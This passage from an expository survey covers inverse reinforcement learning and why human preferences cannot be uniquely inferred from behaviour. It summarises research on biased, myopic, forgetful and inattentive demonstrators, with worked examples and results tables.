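$$P(\pi|R) = \sum_g P(\pi|R,g)\,P(g),$$

so the observer must first decide how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

The possible losses are large. Suppose an assistant chooses the person's lunch, and each option is worth between −1 and 1. If the assistant always picks the stall, it could lose 2 per lunch, because the person may value the stall at −1 and the canteen at 1. Tossing a coin limits the worst average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward for which its suboptimality gap (how much worse it does than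 the best policy) is at least half the largest gap possible.

A similar result has since appeared in the economic theory of choice. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an agent that interprets a menu and then picks its favourite from the options as it understands them. Under two basic conditions on the interpretation, the agent's choices are compatible with any preferences. In a version of the model with more structure, the choices fully identify the preferences.

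### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. It might seem to exclude a planner that just lists everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy $\pi$ but which nobody would accept as a description of a person:

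- A perfect maximiser gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ does in each state, and 0 for anything else.
- A perfect minimiser gets −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the lowest reward.
- An indifferent agent gets 0 for everything and follows $\pi$ anyway.

In the lunch example, the maximiser's reward looks sensible because it amounts to a preference for the stall on dry days and the canteen on wet ones. Over a longer stretch of behaviour, it would also reward the person for forgetting their umbrella and walking back to get it. An assistant with the minimiser's reward would steer the person away from everything they now do, and one with the indifferent agent's reward would have no reason to do anything.

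All three pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any compatible pair produces the policy when the planner runs on the reward, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only a few extra lines on top of the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this". If those lines have length $c$, then

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \leq K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c,$$

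where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity.

Every explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. The opposite reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that first reverses it back, which makes the program hardly any longer. If one explanation is that the person likes the stall and is fairly good at getting there, another is that they hate the stall and are fairly bad at avoiding it.

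These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the correct explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters, but they would need to know the correct explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that favouring simple explanations would actively mislead the observer, because any explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to give the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so the policy alone may not contain this information.

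The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If the brain works by combining goals with biases, a reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and even a small difference matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. But no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so an observer cannot check whether the reasonable explanation has this advantage, even over its mirror image.

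Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs still score well on simplicity when slow programs also count as complex. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow an observer to describe the person as indifferent in half of all situations and as a perfect maximiser in the other half.

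### Why more environments do not help

The ambiguity in the first section is milder because the observer there knows the planner, so demonstrations in other environments can reduce it. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, even one environment may be enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the transition probabilities under which behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

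If the planner is unknown, observing the person in new environments can rule out some explanations but never all the wrong ones. If the person starts going to the stall on rainy days once a sign shows its opening hours, a dislike of rain no longer explains their behaviour. However, the behaviour still fits a perfect maximiser rewarded for visiting stalls with signs, or an indifferent agent whose policy responds to signs. An observer who finds these explanations absurd is relying on what they already know about people. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers all such tests, because it assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

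*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs. Several world models, or accounts of how the environment works, may fit an agent's past behaviour, and they can imply different actions once the environment changes. The paper therefore looks for the set of actions the agent might take, rather than trying to identify a single world model.

### Assumptions from outside the data

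People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Almost everyone would call anchoring on a social security number a mistake and a liking for chocolate a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which favour one compatible pair over another and which nobody could learn from behaviour alone. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are assumptions of this kind, but they are too strong for people with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weaker ones, combined with enough data, would suffice.

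Commenters on Armstrong's forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* debated at length whether a few would be enough. One proposed a simple test. That morning they had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. They argued that a reward that makes stabbing the better choice must be wrong, and that one that makes the two choices equal is probably wrong too. This test excludes the minimiser and the indifferent agent, but the maximiser passes because it gets a reward for whatever the person did.

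Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward is easy, but that many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one. An observer who kept adding examples until only the right reward remained would in effect have written it by hand. The commenter answered that each test excludes a large class of rewards, so the share of harmful ones must fall quickly.

Another commenter pointed out that simple constraints can be wrong. Suppose the observer assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If people are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, the observer must infer that they want that future.

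The first commenter, when asked for details, suggested scoring each planner-reward pair on how well the planner predicts behaviour, how much reward the person's actual choices earn, and how simple the planner and reward are. A reward for doing exactly what the person did scores perfectly on both prediction and reward earned, so only the penalty on complex rewards counts against it. A heavy penalty would reduce the reward to a few broad goals and treat everything else as error, while a light one would treat errors as goals. The data don't determine how heavy the penalty should be. The commenter is right that the theorem doesn't show how many assumptions an observer needs, but under this proposal the observer must still decide how much of a person's behaviour to call a mistake.

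A few assumptions might be enough if they helped an algorithm to learn from what people have written about themselves. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers giving an algorithm a handful of labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases. In the optimistic case, the algorithm learns from these roughly what a preference is, and can then use psychology papers and novels as evidence. Without the examples, it could treat a psychology paper only as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases can't be cleanly separated. Armstrong notes that anchoring is formally much like a taste, and very unlike other biases such as hindsight bias, so the algorithm might misclassify cases as soon as it moved beyond the examples.

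A commenter there suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such a difference may point to a bias. The comparison works only if the same preference underlies both, and it cannot reveal a bias that affects both equally.

An observer might also look at how the demonstrator makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she may have looked at the cards and concluded that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may have looked at his confidence and concluded that he will probably win. Her action is the same under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. The observer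 could use her reasoning to tell them apart, but only by being sure which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

Even a complete description of an agent's reasoning may not determine its goal. Armstrong's post describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. The switch may force the machine to act against its goal, free it to pursue a goal it had all along, or change the goal. The machine's full program is only a few lines long, and it is consistent with all three interpretations.

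*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether there is always a fixed reward to find. It argues that people construct some preferences as they go and hold values they cannot compare on a single scale. If so, a normative assumption partly defines what the person wants, and no amount of data could show that the assumption is correct.

### Good prediction with the wrong reward

Even if an observer ignores the degenerate pairs, choosing the plausible model that predicts best can fail, as Steinhardt and Evans (2017) explain in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans, it may fall below 99%. The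 observer would then choose the first model, which wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task when a shortcut to the goal appears.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is rich enough that the right goal should improve detailed predictions. For example, someone who studies for an exam chooses different pages from someone who reads for fun. They accept the point but doubt that it always holds. They note that in language modelling, programs that represented the grammatical structure of sentences had predicted the next word less well than programs that ignored it.

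Steinhardt and Evans also simulate an observer who watches Alice put off writing a paper. She has nine days, the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer tries to infer how much finishing is worth to her. A rational person would start on the first day or never. An observer who assumes optimal choice with random noise is very confident after six days of waiting that finishing is worth less than 1. When Alice finishes on the last possible day, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise, and the estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate effort extra weight, and never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. But Steinhardt and Evans had to include that bias as a possibility in the observer's model in advance.

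More varied data would not always separate goals from mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a huge range of situations, but people who know about addiction may still doubt that it is true. They conclude that standard IRL would get his values wrong even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. They mention giving more weight to choices that people make after long reflection as one way forward, but this is itself a normative assumption.

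### An attempt to learn the bias

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the repair with a few extra assumptions. Their simulated demonstrators moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Five kinds of demonstrator had a bias:

- Naive hyperbolic discounters set out for a large reward but stop at a smaller one on the way.
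- Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters foresee the temptation and take a longer, riskier route around it.
- Myopic demonstrators plan only a few steps ahead.
- Overconfident demonstrators think the most likely result of a move is even likelier than it is.
- Underconfident demonstrators think it is less likely than it is.

An optimal demonstrator made six, and a noisy version of each, choosing by the Boltzmann formula, made twelve.

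The observer represented the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation of Q-values. Given a grid and a reward, the network outputs a policy. Once the network has learned to match a demonstrator, the observer can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the policy fits the demonstrator's behaviour on a new grid.

Both of Shah and colleagues' algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. This assumption can't distinguish a demonstrator who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative, so each algorithm needs another. The first, IRL with rewards, assumes that the observer already knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It trained a neural network to model the demonstrator's planning on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The second, IRL without rewards, assumes that the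 demonstrator is close to optimal. It trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent and did not adjust it to the demonstrator. The score is the reward that a perfect planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

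| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, with known rewards | Learn, without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Noisy naive hyperbolic | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy sophisticated hyperbolic | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
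| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, but the gains varied widely between demonstrators. With known rewards, learning scored 21 and 24 points more than the better fixed assumption for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It gained 4 to 5 points for the hyperbolic discounters without noise and for the noisy myopic demonstrator. For the other seven demonstrators, it gained less than a point or did worse, including a loss of about 5 points for each of the overconfident ones.

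Without known rewards, the algorithm never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by more than 2.5 points. It averaged 86.4%, almost the same as the 85.7% an observer would average by using the better assumption for each demonstrator. The algorithm seems to have learned how noisy the demonstrators were, which is useful, but little about their biases. The large gains needed 7,000 examples in which the observer already knew what the demonstrator wanted.

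Shah and colleagues also removed the step that starts the planner near optimality. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the resulting network predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% when the step was included. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this combination of better predictions and worse inferred rewards, so an observer who judged the algorithms by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

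The neural network also introduced errors of its own. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choices, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for the six demonstrators without noise. Although five of them were biased, the exact planner averaged 96%, compared with 87% for learning with known rewards. On the noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner averaged only 48%, compared with 92%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assuming near-optimality is safer in general. It also didn't include real people, whose biases may differ from one task to the next.

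Some later work again assumes a particular kind of bias and learns only its details. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers the memory's unknown features from a person's behaviour. The observer must supply the general form of the memory model, and the method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works. It would not fit someone who remembers perfectly well but has always been wrong about the stall's opening hours.

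## Agents with limited planning, memory or attention

People with limited time, memory or attention tend to make the same mistake each time they face the same situation. The Boltzmann model instead assumes that mistakes are spread randomly across options and that serious ones are rare. An observer who uses this model to explain a repeated, serious mistake will usually infer that the demonstrator wanted the result, and more data will make the observer more confident in that inference.

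### A planner with a short horizon

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the right path gives a reward of 10 three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right path is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, so it is much better. But this demonstrator plans for only three time steps, the present one and the next two, so they don't count the reward of 10 and always go left.

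The observer knows that the left path pays 1 and wants to infer the far reward, $R$. Under the optimality assumption, going left means that

$$0.729\,R \leq 1, \quad\text{so}\quad R \leq 1.37.$$

Adding noise doesn't fix this. If $R$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 1, the Boltzmann model predicts a left turn only 0.2% of the time, so ten in a row would be practically impossible. Suppose instead that the demonstrator chooses noisily based only on the rewards they can see, which are 1 on the left and nothing on the right. They then go left 73% of the time, and a Boltzmann observer with the same $\beta$ infers that $R$ is exactly 0, whatever the far reward is. More choices shrink the standard error, from 0.31 after 100 to 0.03 after 10,000, but the estimate is still wrong by 10. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either. Because the demonstrator goes left more often than right, every positive $\beta$ gives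 an estimate of $R$ below 1.37.

A second choice can separate a short horizon from a low reward. Suppose the right path now pays $R$ after two steps instead of three, and the left path pays 2 instead of 1. The demonstrator can now see the reward of 10, values the right path at 8.1 and goes right. A full planner would go right only if $R$ were at least 2.47, but would have gone left in the first choice only if $R$ were at most 1.37. No value of $R$ therefore fits both choices under full planning, while a three-step horizon fits both with any $R$ of at least 2.47. The left path's reward has to rise because, if it stayed at 1, a full planner with $R$ between 1.23 and 1.37 would also make both choices.

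The second choice works because the observer considers only a few explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that others remain possible, such as a strong dislike of walking the third step.

### Simulated biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan compared many biases in the same way. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation of how much a state is worth to an optimal planner:

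$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Repeating this update for every state eventually gives the optimal values. The researchers created biased demonstrators by changing one part of it at a time:

- Boltzmann demonstrators replace the maximum with an average that favours better actions.
- Optimists and pessimists change the transition probabilities to make good outcomes seem likelier or less likely. Others misjudge how predictable outcomes are.
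- Demonstrators with prospect bias transform the reward so that losses and gains count differently.
- Extremal demonstrators care about the best single moment instead of the total.
- Myopic demonstrators use a lower discount factor or stop the calculation after a few steps, and others discount hyperbolically.

Each of 20 random environments had ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the demonstrator's bias and its strength, watched up to 30 steps, and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Many biases made inference harder, especially in extreme forms. But every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the demonstrator revealed more about the reward than an optimal demonstrator, and optimists revealed the most.

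Biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour does, because it sometimes depends on parts of the reward that make no difference to an optimal planner. In one grid, an optimal demonstrator always took a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1, so the observer could tell the two cases apart.

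Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Short-sighted drivers overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged. Watching a driver with a three-step horizon gave the observer half the information needed to identify the reward function, while watching one with a seven-step horizon gave less than 1%. The researchers suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

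These gains require the right behavioural model. Observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, with $\beta = 10$, lost so much accuracy that some would have done better to keep their initial beliefs. In another grid, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a reward at the bottom because a larger one at the top was beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the bottom reward was worth nearly as much as the top one.

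An approximate model of the agent's bias was often good enough. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or who confused the two types of myopia (a low discount factor and a short horizon), often did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The two paths help to explain this. Suppose an observer wrongly thinks that the demonstrator sees every reward but discounts steeply, by an unknown factor $\gamma$. Going left in the first choice then means $R \leq 1/\gamma^3$, and going right in the second means $R \geq 2/\gamma^2$. Both can hold only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.5, which makes $R$ at least 8. The observer therefore correctly infers that the far reward is large, despite misunderstanding why the demonstrator went left.

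### Fitting the noise level

A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate $\beta$ from data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by adding a calibration stage. The observer first asks the demonstrator to pursue a few known rewards, picks the $\beta$ that best explains the resulting behavior, and then uses that $\beta$ to infer an unknown reward.

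In the simulations, demonstrators moved around coloured grids. The observer saw five demonstrations for each of four known rewards, and then five for an unknown reward. A fitted $\beta$ led to a smaller suboptimality gap than the usual default of 1 for myopic and extremal demonstrators, but made little difference for optimists and pessimists. Even where fitting helped, an observer using the fitted $\beta$ often did much worse than one who knew the exact bias.

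The path example shows how a fitted $\beta$ can help without giving the right answer. During calibration, the observer knows that $R$ is 10 and sees the demonstrator go left 73% of the time. Every positive $\beta$ predicts more right turns than left, so the best fit is $\beta = 0$, which treats the choices as carrying no information. The observer then learns nothing about the next far reward, but this is better than concluding that it is worthless.

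With unlimited data a wrong $\beta$ only changes the scale of the reward, as the section on small errors explained. With five demonstrations, it also determines how much the observer trusts each one. Ghosal and colleagues show that overestimating $\beta$ is the more dangerous error. If a choice loses $\Delta$ compared with the best option under the true reward, the probability that the model gives it under that reward is at most

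$$e^{-\beta\Delta}.$$

For a mistake that costs 2, this limit is 14% when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.005% when $\beta$ is 5. A single mistake can therefore lead an observer that sets $\beta$ too high to reject the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low $\beta$ if there is no good estimate of it.

They also looked at why fitting $\beta$ worked for some biases and not for others. The best $\beta$ for a myopic demonstrator hardly varied between rewards, so a value from the calibration stage carried over to new tasks. For optimists it varied much more, and at some strengths of optimism the Boltzmann model couldn't match their behaviour with any reward. When demonstrators were extremely myopic, with a discount factor of 0.1, the model matched their behaviour closely but did so about equally well with every reward tested, so the observer couldn't tell which one was right.

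In a study of the same method, seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Fitting $\beta$ made the rewards inferred from their steering more accurate. It made little difference for the route comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The method requires people to pursue a reward that somebody else has chosen, which may be much harder in ordinary life than in a grid.

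### Planning with a search budget

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the planning itself. Their demonstrator plans a little, acts and then plans again. For each round of planning, the model draws a random limit on the number of situations the demonstrator can consider. The search favours situations that seem close to the goal, with some randomness, and produces a partial plan towards a promising one. The demonstrator follows this plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens.

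A demonstrator like this can walk past a key, find out later that they need it, and go back. They can also fail permanently. In one test puzzle, where each key opens only one door, a demonstrator uses their first key to get closer to a blue gem without realising that the route requires two keys they should have collected first.

The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a set of hypotheses, each of which combines a goal with a partial plan. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and replaces those with very little weight. The observer extends a hypothesis's plan only when that plan runs out, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal. In the example above, the observer correctly concludes that the goal is the blue gem, even though the demonstrator can no longer reach it.

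Eight people watched ten recordings of the puzzle and guessed the goal as the action unfolded. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality. For example, when a demonstrator turned back to fetch a second key, people inferred that the demonstrator wanted the blue gem. The Boltzmann observer still favoured the yellow one, because that model often treats a step backwards as noise.

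With three-quarters of each recording complete, the search-budget observer ranked the true goal first in 74% of the key puzzles and in 87% of the tests in a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible goals. The Boltzmann observer scored 33% and 5%, no better than guessing, because its calculation of the optimal values never finished. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a version that used the recordings in advance to decide which states to calculate, it scored 80% and 100%. The search-budget observer's advantage at that stage therefore came from needing less computation, not from a better account of people's mistakes.

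Most of these recordings came from simulated demonstrators, many of which planned exactly as the observer assumed. On recordings of five people, the score in the key puzzle was 79%, which suggests that the model doesn't have to match a person's planning exactly. But the observer only had to pick one of three gems, rather than work out how much each was worth.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the budget as well as the reward. Each demonstrator, or group of similar demonstrators, has its own distribution over budgets $b$, with parameters $\eta_i$, while the reward parameters $\theta$ are the same for all of them. The probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets:

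$$\pi_i(a|s) = \sum_b p(b|\eta_i)\;\pi(a|s; R_\theta, b).$$

The observer adjusts $\theta$ and $\eta_i$ together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Many planning methods build up their answer in steps, so a single search to a depth of 20 also gives the predictions for every smaller depth. This is faster than a separate calculation for each budget.

Jacob and colleagues tried the model in three settings. In mazes, simulated demonstrators with search depths from 1 to 20 headed for one of five exits. In a game with 46,994 recorded rounds, one person described a colour and another had to pick it out from three. The budget in this game was the number of times the players reasoned about each other's reasoning. In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player considered. The scores for the mazes and chess are the percentage of moves each model predicted correctly, and the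 scores for the colour game are the percentage of rounds in which the model identified the colour the speaker meant.

| Setting | Demonstrators | Rival model | Rival's score | Budget model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated | Boltzmann | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, grouped by skill | People | Boltzmann | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | People | Boltzmann | 83.5 | 82.7 |
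| Chess, grouped by player's rating | People | Search with varying exploration | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The large gain in the mazes came from demonstrators who followed the budget model exactly. The observer recovered their budgets almost perfectly but still predicted fewer than half of their moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so even in this ideal test, knowing how the demonstrators planned was not enough to work out accurately what they wanted.

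With real people, the new model did about as well as its rivals, but the budgets it found were plausible. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, and speakers considered how a listener might misunderstand them only when the colours were hard to tell apart. However, these tests provide little evidence about inferring unknown rewards, especially in chess, where Jacob and colleagues could assume that everyone wanted to win.

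### Forgetting and missing observations

Someone who plans well can still act strangely if they forget things. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulate a walker in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the walker earns a reward by going to whichever arm of the T has the same object. At every step, the walker forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability $\theta$. The walker works out what the object probably was from the memories that remain, then chooses the best action for that belief, with a little noise.

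If $\theta$ is 0.4, a simulated walker has a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting after three steps. With three sightings from about the same time, the chance of remembering at least one is 52%. The walkers had learned to cope with their forgetfulness, so those with $\theta = 0.4$ stayed near the object to see it more often. Those with $\theta = 0.7$ went back to check, and those with $\theta = 1$ skipped the room and guessed. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the return trips that the walkers liked the room.

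The observer knows the reward but not $\theta$ or what the walker remembers at any moment. It therefore considers 11 values of $\theta$ and simulates many possible memories for each. After every action, the observer gives more weight to the values that made that action likely. The values 0.4 and 0.6 can be hard to tell apart at first, but the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left alone the walkers with good memories and reminded the more forgetful ones of what they had seen. It told those with the worst memories where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

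An observer can also go wrong when the demonstrator knows something that the record leaves out. Suppose the park stall from the lunch example is shut on one day in five, and a wasted walk there is worth 2 less than a meal at the canteen. The owner sends the person a message every morning, so over 100 days they go to the stall on the 80 days when it is open and to the canteen on the other 20. An observer who doesn't know about the messages will think that the person takes a gamble every day. If a meal at the stall is worth $D$ more than one at the canteen, that gamble is worth

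$$0.8D - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8D - 0.4.$$

If $D$ is 1, the walk looks worthwhile every day, so the 20 canteen lunches look like mistakes. An observer who assumes the person is optimal has to conclude that the gamble is worth exactly nothing, which makes $D$ 0.5. In fact, every choice was correct, and the record is consistent with any positive $D$. *More Than Irrational* avoids this problem by assuming that the observer sees everything the walker sees, but an observer with only a list of lunches doesn't.

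### Limited attention

People also leave things out of their plans because they don't notice them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who picks a set of objects $C$ to pay attention to, and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of each set is

$$P(C|s) \propto \exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\big).$$

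Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the return the driver can actually expect from a plan that considers only the objects in $C$. The number of objects, $|C|$, represents mental effort. The last term adds a bias $\lambda$ for each object of a given kind. For example, a driver from a warm place may have a negative bias for ice.

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice improves a driver's expected return by 5 but takes effort worth 1. A driver with no bias notices the ice 98% of the time. A driver with a bias of −10 notices it only 0.2% of the time, and so drives over it despite liking ice no more than the first driver does.

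Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid and tried to recover their biases from their routes, assuming that the observer knew the reward. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but poor for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, so drivers nearly always notice one, whatever their bias. If noticing a car improves the expected return by 60, a driver with a bias of −50 still notices it more than 99.9% of the time. Biases about the obstacles that matter most to drivers are therefore the hardest to estimate from routes, because they rarely affect what drivers do.

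In another test, the researchers gave an IRL algorithm 100 routes from a driver who tended to ignore ice. The algorithm knew the true reward but could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between two cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and the amount of noise. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best policy the algorithm could find mostly crossed only the first, and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

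This shows that changing the reward can't always reproduce the effects of inattention, but two bonuses give the reward little flexibility. A separate reward for every square would probably have matched the routes better, but it would have represented the driver's inattention as a preference for particular patches of ice.

The method also worked with simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes taken from recordings by the driverless-car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases affecting which vehicles a driver noticed. However, each driver paid attention to only one other vehicle for the whole trip. Banerjee and colleagues did not infer rewards and attention together or test the method on real drivers, and they leave both to future work.

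### Choosing situations that reveal a limit

Some situations reveal nothing about a person's limits, however often they come up. A reward two steps away can't distinguish someone who plans three steps ahead from someone who plans ten. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, calculate in advance how much each situation is likely to reveal. Their measure is the expected information gain, which is the average drop in the observer's uncertainty about the limits $\theta$ after watching the behaviour $\mathcal{D}$ in a situation $\xi$:

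$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta|\mathcal{D},\xi)\big].$$

They tested it with a planning game in which the player pays 1 to uncover each hidden reward in a branching tree and then picks a path. Simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead and could remember two or five of the rewards they had uncovered.

A two-level tree revealed almost nothing about a player's planning horizon, and the observer identified the horizon correctly a third of the time, the same rate as guessing. Deeper trees were much better, but the best depth depended on the purpose. The six-level tree gave the most information about the horizon on average, but only the five-level tree let the observer identify all three horizons correctly in a test with a few games per player. Three-level trees gave the most information per click for four of the six types of player, which matters if real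 people have to play.

Dubey and colleagues also report that, with the two-level tree, their algorithm correctly identified every player with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory. This is probably just a result of how the algorithm breaks ties. The tree provided no information, and the algorithm was right for one in six players overall, as it would be if it gave the same answer for everyone.

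The researchers also trained a neural network to estimate the information gain faster, and it ranked the trees correctly. The simple rule of choosing the largest tree also ranked them correctly in the test that inferred horizon and memory together, which the researchers attributed to the small range of designs they compared. The observer knew the rewards, as in the studies of memory and attention, so the method finds situations that expose a person's limits but not necessarily ones that separate limits from preferences.

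### Discounting that changes over time

An observer who knows someone's limits exactly may still be unable to tell what they would choose without them. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this for the way people weigh future rewards. They replace the usual weight $\gamma^t$ on a reward $t$ steps away with any function $d(t)$ that starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. This covers hyperbolic discounting, where $d(t) = 1/(1+kt)$, and planning with a short horizon, where the weight is 1 up to some number of steps and 0 afterwards.

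Under every function except the exponential one, a person's preferences can change simply because time passes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home is worth 0. With $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1.$$

But once the person has paid and is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they would rather go home.

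Their behaviour then depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home, so doesn't buy the membership. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting must therefore still choose among these models of behaviour.

Suppose the observer correctly assumes that the person is naive and has a $\beta$ of 1. This person buys a membership 73% of the time and, once inside, exercises 27% of the time. The true rewards explain these figures, but so does a very different set, with 1 for buying the membership, 4 for exercising and −10 for the effects afterwards. With this second set, exercising is again worth $4 - 10/2 = -1$ at the gym. At the start, the person expects to buy the membership and go straight home, which is worth 1.

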